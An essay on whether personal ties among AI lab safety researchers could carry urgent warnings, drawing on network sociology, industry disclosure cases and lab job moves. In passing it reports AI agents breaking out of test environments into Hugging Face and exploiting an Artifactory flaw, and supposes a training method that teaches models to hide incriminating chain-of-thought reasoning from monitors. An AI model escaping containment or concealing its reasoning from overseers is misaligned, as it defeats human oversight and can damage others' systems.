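# Personal ties and job moves among safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and whether they could carry urgent warnings

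## What an urgent warning between laboratories is and how it can travel

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are rival companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and are known in the field as frontier laboratories. Each employs safety researchers, who find, measure or reduce dangerous behaviour and misuse of the models. Some try to provoke a model into harmful acts before its release, while others write programs that monitor its behaviour or study its internal workings to explain that behaviour. Many know people at the other two companies from an earlier job, a joint paper, a training programme or a conference. These personal ties let researchers contact each other without going through either employer. An urgent warning is information about a present danger on which another laboratory could act within hours or days. It is hard to tell whether personal ties could carry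 such a warning, because private calls and messages leave few public traces. Parts of the contracts and of the official channels are on the public record, but much of the rest is inference.

Even the number of safety researchers is uncertain. The companies would not supply figures to Olson (2026) for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column of 18 March, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, reports an estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at the three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373. Glass.ai counted broadly, including people with generic job titles, fellows on temporary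 contracts and even participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called the figures too low, but offered none of their own. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, so a count of safety jobs misses much of it.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum, gives a much smaller estimate of 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Its author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then settled each number by "an intuitive guess". The post counted only teams that work full time on technical safety. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people, and the author conceded a possible undercount. Different definitions explain part of the gap between 40 and 119 at Anthropic, and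 growth between the two counts may explain some more.

For a warning about how a model behaves, the narrower group is probably the one that matters, since these are the people who would recognise the danger. The forum post's numbers give 2,250 possible pairs of researchers at different companies (40 × 30 + 40 × 15 + 30 × 15). Only a few of those pairs would have to know each other for a message to be able to travel between companies, though this calculation doesn't show that anyone has sent a warning this way.

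### Four warnings and what each gives away

A warning costs its sender something, and how much depends on the subject.

A laboratory might need to warn others that a model has acted outside its test environment, the closed-off computer system where the laboratory tries it out. This has already happened. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* recounts how OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the AI software repository Hugging Face, and how Anthropic, Meta and Google then reported intrusions by their own AI. Another laboratory would want to know how the model got out, what traces it left in the logs and what kind of task it was working on. The answers would reveal what a possibly unreleased model can do and how the laboratory sending the warning designs its tests. Giving them would also mean admitting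 that containment failed, which is a matter for lawyers if the model damaged someone else's systems.

A flaw in software that several laboratories use is much easier to talk about. The receiver needs to know the product, the version, how the flaw works and how to close it for now. The sender reveals that it runs the product and perhaps that something got in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) describes such a flaw, which an OpenAI research model found and exploited in Artifactory, a file repository made by an outside supplier, JFrog. The 8 July entry in OpenAI's timeline of the incident records that the company notified JFrog, but mentions no rival laboratory. Reporting a flaw to the maker is the usual route, and it is sensible because the maker can repair the product for everybody. But other customers stay exposed until the repair arrives,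 and a direct warning could prompt them to switch off the affected feature. However, every extra person who hears of an open flaw could leak it.

Stolen model weights are a harder case. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The laboratory receiving the warning would need to know how the thief got in, which accounts and network addresses the thief used, and whether a supplier or contractor that both companies use was involved. The sender would be disclosing the theft, possibly before its customers and investors knew, and much about how it guards its most valuable property. If the police are investigating, they may also want the theft kept secret.

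The last example is a training method that makes models harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and laboratories read this chain of thought, or have programs read it, to catch misbehaviour. Suppose one laboratory finds that a certain method teaches its model to leave out the incriminating parts, and suspects that a rival is days away from using the same method. The rival would need to know what the method rewards, at which stage of training, and how the sender measured the effect, all of which is part of the sender's training recipe. A laboratory can warn of a software flaw without describing its models, but it can hardly give this warning without revealing a secret. A vague version ("be careful with that kind of reward") reveals little but is a weak reason to stop an expensive training run.

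### What a personal tie can and cannot do

A warning of any of these kinds must reach someone who can act on it, arrive in time, and be credible to the recipient. The sender must also have permission to send it.

A personal tie gives the sender a name and a phone number to use instead of a general address. But a safety researcher usually cannot patch a server, cancel login credentials or halt a training run alone. For a software flaw or a theft, the right recipient is probably a security engineer, whom the safety researcher may not know. The friend who takes the call therefore often has to pass the warning to someone else in the company.

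Two people who trust each other could also save hours or days because they need no introductions or meeting, but they cannot shorten the time the sender's own company takes to notice the danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In OpenAI's timeline, an agent tested and shared working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, thirteen days after that alert. For part of that time, presumably nobody who might have phoned a friend at Anthropic understood what there was to report.

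A personal tie seems most useful for getting a warning believed. Early warnings are incomplete, and a rival has a motive to exaggerate because a false alarm could slow a competitor down. Someone who has worked with the sender for two years knows whether they tend to raise false alarms, though friendship can also make a mistaken warning more credible. This trust is hard to pass on. The receiver's manager hears only that an acquaintance at another company, perhaps unnamed, is worried, and has to decide whether that justifies stopping work.

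With permission, a tie does not help at all. An employee owes the employer the same secrecy whether the listener is an old friend or a stranger. Three kinds of contract term come up constantly in this subject, and they do different things:

- A **confidentiality agreement**, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids disclosing an employer's non-public information.
- A **non-disparagement clause** forbids criticising the employer, even with facts that are already public.
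- A **non-compete clause** bars a departing employee from joining a rival for a set time.

The confidentiality agreement restricts warnings from a current employee, since nearly everything in the four examples is non-public. A non-disparagement clause matters more for a former employee who wants to call the old employer's model dangerous. A non-compete clause affects the personal ties between companies by delaying an employee's move to a rival, and what the employee knows may be out of date by the time they arrive.

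Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that let its researchers pass such information to friends could weaken its own claim to protection, so even a sympathetic manager has another reason to insist on approval from the company's lawyers, security staff or communications staff. Whistleblower statutes let researchers bypass their employer only when they report to recipients named in the law.

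Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the companies police private conversation. In October 2026 the commentator thezvi wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current laboratory employees give fewer interviews about catastrophic risk than former ones do, mostly because of cultural pressure and sometimes for lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. That is one observer's view, and it concerns speaking in public. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* guessed that legal and communications staff would approve sharing safety research with other laboratories more readily than publishing it, because a private message carries less risk of bad press. If the guess is right, a researcher who asks first may get permission more easily than expected, though asking takes time.

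### The formal channel

A formal channel is a way of sharing information that the employers have agreed to, with named contacts and rules. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six member firms, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026).

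In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. The first is vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and model autonomy. The firms' lawyers helped set this scope.

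Stolen weights would fit under threats, and a model that leaves its test environment would fit under autonomy. The other two examples fit less well. Artifactory is not an AI model, though a security flaw in it could count as a route of attack on one. A training method that spoils monitoring does weaken a model's safety, but the Forum's examples of weaknesses are all things that an attacker does from outside. As *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, the full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers these two examples or how the members would enforce it.

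The Forum also does not publish a list of contacts. According to its announcement, it helped notify "researcher counterparts" at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. The phrase suggests that the people at either end of the formal channel are sometimes researchers who may know each other anyway. The agreement would give them permission to share information, which they would not have merely as friends.

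Public evidence of the channel's use in 2026 is thin. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, but it doesn't give the number of messages, a dated example or how long a message took. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) is more specific. It reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the practice of extracting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. The channel therefore appears to carry information between these rivals, but in this case they were acting against an outside opponent who was costing all three money. This doesn't show that a company would tell a competitor about its own failure, and neither document describes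 a case of that.

The larger doubt is about speed. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes continuous information sharing in all directions from incident reporting to an authority after the event and incident response in real time. The 2025 agreement belongs to information sharing. An urgent warning has the same kind of content but has to move as fast as incident response, and the brief has no category for that combination. Its examples of outsiders who might help during an incident are lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and government bodies, but not rival laboratories. The nine permitted uses of shared information include incident response, but the wording there covers working out procedures and countermeasures "in advance".

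In the channel's favour, the same brief recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early signals that fall below the threshold for an official report, and observes that organisations respond better when they already have relationships with the relevant outsiders. It also acknowledges that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value once participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage. Members that have signed the agreement can still withhold information.

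Competition law is part of that fear. The Forum says its procedures ensure compliance with antitrust rules, and a notice that only describes a software flaw seems harmless. But a message that a laboratory has stopped training its next model for three weeks because of a discovery also gives a competitor information about its release plans. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a London law firm's survey of September's events, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking such exemptions.

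The companies are still building formal arrangements. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in mid-September that OpenAI was working with its two main competitors on steps to address safety problems. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan for a standards body that the three would run without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would also standardise how AI companies report safety incidents, according to Now Finance's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. A common reporting form could make warnings easier to read and compare, but whether it would make them faster depends on who has to approve the form before it is sent.

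## Before the laboratories existed: what was known about information passed between rivals' employees

From the 1970s, sociologists and economists studied how and why engineers helped friends at rival firms. They looked at job tips, technical advice and patent citations, but hardly ever at warnings of danger, so their results apply to urgent warnings mostly by analogy.

### Ties that outlast a job

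In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances often carry news further than close friends do. He defined the strength of a tie as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and favours exchanged. If Anna is close to both Ben and Carla, Ben and Carla will probably get to know each other. Close friends therefore tend to share the same circle, and news that only they pass on keeps reaching people who have already heard it. Ties between otherwise separate circles are nearly always weak.

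Granovetter studied professionals, technicians and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the job through a contact, only 16.7% were seeing that contact at least twice a week at the time, while 55.6% saw them less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Many of these contacts were old college friends or former colleagues. In 84% of the cases he traced, the tip came directly from the employer or through one intermediary.

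Granovetter himself reported the objection that most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances would supply most of the tips even if each were less useful. He had no data on how many of each his subjects had, and left the question open. Much later, researchers ran experiments in which LinkedIn suggested different kinds of new contacts to different users. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* reports that the results supported Granovetter, but that the most helpful ties were moderately weak ones, between people who had about ten acquaintances in common.

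A former colleague who now works at another laboratory fits that description well. Granovetter observed that a person who changes jobs links old colleagues to new ones, and that maintaining such links may be the most important function of professional conferences. But passing on a warning may end a career, a risk that hardly arises with a job tip. Granovetter later acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Granneman's *Notes on The Strength of Weak Ties revisited*, that close friends are more motivated to help and usually easier to reach. Motivation probably matters more for a risky message than it did for the job tips he studied in Boston.

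Patent citations suggest that such links still carry knowledge after someone has left. A patent must cite the earlier patents it builds on, so economists can use citations to trace who drew on whose work. *Gone but not forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) estimates that about 50% more knowledge flows back to a place where an inventor used to live than if the inventor had never lived there. A large part of this effect ran through institutional links, so friendship doesn't explain all of it. An earlier working paper by Agrawal and colleagues found that old ties mattered most between different fields of technology, where people have fewer other ways of learning from each other.

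Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, studied a situation closer to that of rival laboratories, asking whether a company that loses an employee then learns from the company that hired them. Using some 42,000 patents held by 154 semiconductor firms, they identified 450 moves between 1980 and 1994 by finding inventors named on the patents of two different firms. They then counted how often the old employer cited the new one, controlling for alliances between the firms, hiring in the opposite direction and similarities in their technology. These citations rose by about 25% after a move to a distant firm, but did not rise significantly after a move within the same metropolitan area (or, outside the United States, the same country).

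Their explanation is that engineers who live near each other already have many ways to share information, so one more contact adds little. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. If the semiconductor result carries over, which is very uncertain, a researcher's move between two companies in San Francisco adds less to what those companies can learn from each other than a move between San Francisco and London.

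Corredoira and Rosenkopf point out that the patent evidence may not reflect direct contact, since people may start paying more attention to a firm's published work after a former colleague joins it. One of their alternative statistical models also failed to reproduce the effect. They looked for citations over the five years after a move, which is reasonable for patents but doesn't show whether a message could arrive within days.

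### Trading know-how in the steel industry

*Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988), a book chapter based on an article from the previous year, is the best-known source of direct accounts of engineers passing secrets to rivals. Von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimill companies, whose plants melt scrap in electric furnaces. He chose the four largest, six others at random, and Quanex, which other managers had named as an exception to the practice of trading know-how. All except Quanex traded proprietary know-how, some with direct competitors. Some also trained a rival's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

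A typical trade began when an engineer with a problem phoned someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer gave him the answer if it was useful but not crucial to his own firm, and if the caller seemed knowledgeable enough to help him one day. Nobody kept a tally, but the caller knew that he owed a favour. Senior managers at the minimills generally knew about this and approved, but von Hippel heard of more furtive trading in some other industries. The engineers' judgement was not perfect. One firm was earning an extra $140 a ton because no other minimill could roll a certain shape of steel, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade association meeting.

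Von Hippel reduced the engineer's decision about whether to share know-how to two quantities. R is what a piece of know-how is worth to a firm when its rival has it too, and ΔR is the extra value when the rival doesn't. Suppose two firms each hold one equally valuable piece that the other lacks. If neither shares, each has R + ΔR. If both share, each has two pieces but no exclusivity, so each has 2R. Both therefore do better by sharing when R is greater than ΔR, meaning that the know-how each receives is worth more than the exclusivity it gives up.

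A firm that takes without giving does better still, with 2R + ΔR, and leaves the other with only R. With invented values of 5 for R and 2 for ΔR, each firm gets 10 if both share and 7 if neither does, while a firm that cheats gets 12 and its victim gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither does. People refrain from cheating because they expect to deal with each other again.

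The value of ΔR can change within weeks. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally traded information freely, stopped when a competition for a big government contract approached, and started again after the award. Given time, a rival could work out most of the solutions they traded alone, but not just before a bid, so the same information became much more valuable then. A laboratory a few weeks from releasing a model is in a similar position, and its staff might become most guarded just when a warning about that model would be most useful.

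Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested whether steel managers decide this way. In August 1987 he sent a questionnaire to 477 technical managers at minimills and speciality steel companies, and 294 sent back usable answers. In the preceding year, 83% had given technical information to a colleague at another steel firm. Only 2% of those asked for help had never given any. Schrader asked half of the managers to describe the last time they had helped and the other half the last time they had refused, which gave him 119 cases of help to compare with 85 refusals.

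Managers were less likely to help a direct competitor or to give away information that was important to their own firm. Even so, the two firms were probably competitors in 29.4% of the cases in which managers helped. Managers were more likely to help someone who could easily have found the answer elsewhere, who knew a lot, or who would probably return the favour. The expectation of a returned favour distinguished help from refusal most clearly. Neither friendship nor the importance of the information to the person asking made a significant difference.

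That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that friends will warn friends. Schrader suggested, however, that friendship may determine whom people ask, even if it doesn't affect the answer. More encouragingly, managers shared information more readily when it concerned things on which steel firms hardly compete, such as maintenance and compliance with safety and environmental rules. This is weak evidence, because the effect was statistically significant only after he had filled in missing answers with estimates. All of his data are also managers' own accounts of what they did.

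### When the information is a warning

In von Hippel's model, a rival's misfortune does not harm the sender. He mentioned, but did not analyse, that chemical companies shared information about the hazards of dioxin, a poisonous by-product of some of their processes. Rivals in such a case have a reason to talk even if they get nothing in return, because an accident at one company can expose all of them to new laws, lawsuits and public anger.

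To allow for this, the calculation needs another term, qH, where H is the harm to the sender's own firm if the rival has the accident and q is the amount by which the warning lowers the chance of that accident. If V is the expected value of the return favour and A is the advantage given away, the sender's firm gains from speaking when V + qH is greater than A. The numbers in this table are invented, and could stand for millions of dollars. For the warning, H is 200 and the message cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%, so the expected harm avoided is 0.10 × 200 = 20.

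| Message | Return favour (V) | Own harm avoided (qH) | Advantage given away (A) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small technical tip | 4 | 0 | 1 | +3 |
| Design secret | 4 | 0 | 10 | −6 |
| Warning | 1 | 20 | 10 | +11 |

The warning is worth sending even though it gives away as much as the design secret and earns a smaller favour in return. That result depends heavily on what else is counted. If the sender's lawyers put the harm from admitting a failure at 15, the gain of 11 becomes a loss of 4, and the warning is worth sending only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 12 percentage points. A late warning is also worth less, because it may prevent nothing once the rival has started the dangerous training run. H could even be negative if the rival's accident frightens customers away from the rival alone, since some of them will come to the sender.

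This is also a calculation for a firm, but an employee makes the call. The steel engineer had his managers' approval and built up favours he could use himself. A safety researcher who calls without approval risks dismissal or a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to the employer, the rival and the public. The call can therefore do the researcher more harm than good even when it greatly benefits the company.

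The steel research concerns small favours repeated for years. An engineer who got a tip could try it the same afternoon and find out whether it worked. Schrader also heard that news of uncooperative behaviour spread quickly in the industry. A grave warning might come once in a career, so the promise of a return favour does little to encourage it. It is also hard to check, because if the rival stops the training run and nothing goes wrong, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

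The steel engineers were also answering requests from people who had called them with a problem. A laboratory that doesn't know it is in danger has no reason to call anybody, so the sender of a warning has to act first and choose whom to call. Schrader's finding about friendship therefore has little bearing on warnings, since he measured how people answer a request, not whom they would think of warning. He also cautioned that trading information may work differently where people change jobs often. That caution applies in California, where the law bans non-compete clauses.

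Von Hippel and Schrader (1996), in *"Managed" informal information trading*, reported that many managers were reluctant to let employees trade even small favours without oversight or records, although firms could gain a good deal from such trading. They described the "scout" system of oil exploration companies as a managed form of it. That system falls somewhere between a phone call to a friend and the formal channels that AI companies now have.

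### Kaminsky and the naming system, 2008

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make the internet's domain name system, or DNS, give out false addresses. DNS turns website names into the numerical addresses computers need, so an attacker could send a bank's customers to a fake copy of its site. The fault was in the system's design, and competing companies had all built it into their products.

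Kaminsky e-mailed Paul Vixie, president of the non-profit that distributed BIND 9, the most widely used DNS software. In Wired's account, *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web*, the message reads like one from a stranger, so friendship played little part in this first step. Vixie phoned him and heard the details. Vixie later recalled in MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* that he then told Kaminsky never to repeat them over an unsecured mobile phone.

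Personal ties mattered a great deal from then on. Vixie contacted the small circle of DNS engineers, and Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, We Have a Problem* recounts that he simply told most of them to get on a flight to Seattle. On 31 March, 16 people from companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Sun met at Microsoft's offices in nearby Redmond. Some had come from as far away as Finland, and many still did not know why they were there. An anonymous report probably would not have persuaded them to come.

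They came because of Vixie's reputation, but Kaminsky still had to convince them. He took over a server running BIND 9 in less than ten seconds while they watched, according to a Wired article quoted in Boing Boing's *How Dan Kaminsky broke and fixed DNS* (2008). An earlier warning without such a demonstration had failed. Duo Security's *The Great DNS Vulnerability of 2008 by Dan Kaminsky* reports that the programmer Daniel J. Bernstein had told the others in 1999 not to make this mistake and that, in Kaminsky's words, no one listened. Bernstein's own software was the only kind the attack did not work on.

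The companies prepared their repairs in secret and released them together on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting. This mattered because attackers can study one company's repair to work out how to attack another company's customers. The repairs made the attack much harder but did not remove the underlying flaw. Sophos, a security company, reported that week that Kaminsky meant to withhold the details until a conference on 6 August. But on 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, published a close guess, and the security firm Matasano, which knew the details, briefly posted a full explanation. Working attack code followed within days. The people making the repairs had kept the secret for more than three months, and it came out 13 days after the repairs were released.

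In the terms used above, A was close to zero. Every company had the same flaw, so none gave away an advantage by discussing it, and Kaminsky was not revealing an employer's failure. A laboratory that wants to warn a rival about its own training method would have to give away an advantage and reveal its own failure, and it may have much less than 99 days.

### Heartbleed, 2014

Six years later, engineers at Google found a flaw, later known as Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, the free encryption software that much of the web relied on. It let outsiders read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Google knew of the flaw by 21 March 2014 and told the OpenSSL project on 1 April, according to a newspaper timeline that the Slashdot contributor bennyboy64 summarised in *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon independently found the same flaw late on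 3 April.

Facebook, Akamai and CloudFlare knew about the Heartbleed flaw before it became public on 7 April, but Cisco, Juniper, Amazon Web Services, Twitter and Yahoo did not, according to bennyboy64's *Heartbleed Sparks 'Responsible' Disclosure Debate*. The Verge's *How do you fix two thirds of the web in secret* describes how CloudFlare was warned by a friend of one of its security engineers. The friend messaged the engineer to ask urgently for an encryption key, and explained the problem only once they had a secure connection and a non-disclosure agreement in place. This suggests that a confidentiality agreement can help a personal contact pass on a warning, if the two sides can sign one quickly.

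Early on 7 April the software company Red Hat alerted several makers of operating systems to the flaw, without giving details, and told them it would be published on 9 April. The same day Finland's national cyber security centre also contacted OpenSSL, "a couple of hours before the advisory was published", as it wrote on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2014). OpenSSL did not know who had told the Finns, and by The Verge's account that forced it to publish at once. Companies that had not been warned in advance learned of the flaw when attackers did.

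Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure* reported that security experts accused Google of selfishness for keeping the flaw from rivals such as Yahoo. The risk of a leak was a fair reason for caution, but nobody has explained publicly why Facebook was told early and Yahoo was not. Friendship may have been only part of the reason. In 2008 Vixie had called the main suppliers together so that they would all hear the same information on the same day. Nobody did that in 2014, and CloudFlare could repair its servers early partly because one of its engineers had a friend who knew about the flaw.

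## 2015 to 2023: how one group of colleagues came to work for rival companies

Many senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know each other because they once had the same employer, whereas the steel engineers often met their rivals at conferences. Several of the oldest ties among the AI companies' staff began at Google.

OpenAI began in 2015 with money from a small circle of Silicon Valley founders and investors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Many of its researchers came from Google Brain, a research group inside Google. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) calls Google Brain the main incubator of the people who built today's leading models. Ilya Sutskever left Google Brain to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei joined Google Brain in October 2015 and moved to OpenAI nine months later. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, stayed at Google Brain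 until 2018, then went to OpenAI. Google also owned DeepMind, a laboratory in London, and merged it with Google Brain in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Someone who left Google Brain for OpenAI in 2016 may therefore have old colleagues at Google DeepMind today without having worked at DeepMind.

### The group that left OpenAI

Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan name eight of them. Dario Amodei had been vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei vice president of safety and policy. Tom Brown was lead author on the paper describing GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Jared Kaplan had worked out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves as it grows. The others were Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Ben Mann. Most had been at OpenAI for two to four years, long enough to know their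 colleagues there well.

The usual explanation for the departure is a disagreement about safety. Fletcher and Khan give that reason for the whole group, and add that Anthropic's first announcements emphasized AI that people can steer and trust. A Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in June 2026 also says the new company promised to put safety first, and that many OpenAI employees took the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither shows how much of the disagreement was about research, commercial plans or Altman himself.

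A researcher's reason for leaving matters if they later need to warn their old company. Someone who left over a technical disagreement might still trust their old colleagues and the company's response to bad news. If they left because they distrusted the management, they might trust an old colleague just as much but expect the company to misuse whatever the colleague passed on.

### Two papers and their ten authors

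Two well-known papers from before the split show how far one small group has dispersed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five research problems concerning accidents with machine-learning systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision.

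A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers worked together on a way to train a system when nobody can write down the right reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a program play video games or control a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward the first program tried to maximise. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to train chatbots.

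The two papers have ten authors in total, two of whom, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked on both. The table gives each author's employer as listed on the papers and their latest confirmed post.

| Author | Employer in 2016 paper | Employer in 2017 paper | Latest confirmed post, and when it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | OpenAI | Anthropic, co-founder and now chief executive, 2021 |
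| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, board member, 2026 |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | (not an author) | Anthropic, co-founder, 2021 |
| John Schulman | OpenAI | (not an author) | Thinking Machines Lab, chief scientist, 2025 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | (not an author) | Not confirmed |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | (not an author) | Not confirmed |
| Tom Brown | (not an author) | None listed | Anthropic, co-founder, 2021 |
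| Jan Leike | (not an author) | DeepMind | Anthropic, 2024 |
| Shane Legg | (not an author) | DeepMind, which he co-founded | Not confirmed |
| Miljan Martic | (not an author) | DeepMind | Not confirmed |

Five of the six people with a confirmed post went to Anthropic, which did not exist when they wrote the papers. It is the latest confirmed employer for four of the five. Leike worked at DeepMind, then led a safety team at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent a few months at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff had started.

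OpenAI has two boards, one for the company and one for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. The Foundation announced that Christiano had joined its board and would attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The committee can halt the release of a model, according to a passage from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general that a reader quoted in the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* on the web forum LessWrong. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and has returned with more authority over the organisation than most safety researchers have.

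Christiano would probably take a warning seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should share evidence about risks openly.

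Amodei, Olah, Brown and Leike each wrote at least one of the two papers with Christiano, which gives Anthropic four direct ties to a member of OpenAI's safety committee. All four depend on him. The table lists no confirmed current employee of OpenAI, so if Christiano could not be reached or could not act, these papers would offer no other known route into the company. If Legg and Martic are still at Google DeepMind, the 2017 paper adds six pairs of co-authors between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two between Google DeepMind and Christiano.

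Reaching a board member also doesn't guarantee reaching someone who can stop a training run that night. The power described in the LessWrong discussion covers releases, and another reader there objected that most of the danger arises during training and internal use. A committee presumably has to meet before it decides anything, although one of its members could call an executive much sooner.

Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. According to the Foundation, he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models in that job. An old friend therefore could not count on him to take a warning about a model's test results to the government.

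None of this shows whether the ten authors still talk to each other, though a joint paper is good evidence that they knew each other in 2016 or 2017. Granovetter found that acquaintances who rarely met could still pass on news of a job, which is encouraging, but the people passing on that news had little to lose. Christiano may also have had less contact with other researchers after he changed jobs. One LessWrong reader had the impression that he largely stopped commenting on the site, and in a group chat that many safety researchers use, around the time he joined the US government. A reply in the same discussion, evidently by Christiano, confirms that he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, so for some of the period he may also have had contractual reasons to say little about the company.

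The choice of papers also makes the result look stronger than it is, because these two became famous and several of their authors went on to found or lead companies. A safety researcher who joined one of the laboratories in 2024 is more likely to know someone of similar rank at a rival than to know the rival's chief executive.

### A network of about 60 leaders

Fletcher and Khan, of Salford Business School, mapped a larger group of about 60 named individuals in leading roles and around 40 organisations. Lines between them represent relations such as jobs, research collaborations or investments. Each line has a direction and a weight, and people and organisations with more lines appear larger.

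More moves start or end at OpenAI than at any other organisation. Many of its people came from Google Brain, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. Some people returned to a company they had left. Kyle Kosic left OpenAI in 2023 to help found Musk's company xAI and returned a year later. Igor Babuschkin, another founder of xAI, had worked at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then DeepMind again.

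The map has several weaknesses as evidence of whether people could pass on warnings. It covers leaders, while Glass.ai's broad count found 373 people working on safety at the three laboratories and xAI. It draws a line between two people who shared an office for three years and also between an investor and a company's founder, though the first pair is in a much better position to warn each other. A job that ended in 2018 can also produce a line, even if the person didn't keep in touch with anyone.

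OpenAI's central position on the map depends partly on whom Fletcher and Khan included. A list mostly of people who founded companies after leaving OpenAI will put OpenAI in the middle, whatever the pattern among ordinary researchers. I expect OpenAI would remain important in a fuller map, given how many of its senior staff moved to competitors, but we can't tell from this one.

The report also contains slips that matter in a study of individuals. It names a former head of safety at OpenAI as Lilian Weng in one chapter and Lillian Wang in another. If the data contain the same mistake, one person would count as two. The report describes Schulman as the primary architect of RLHF, although he did not co-write the 2017 paper and the OpenAI Foundation credits Christiano with foundational work on the method.

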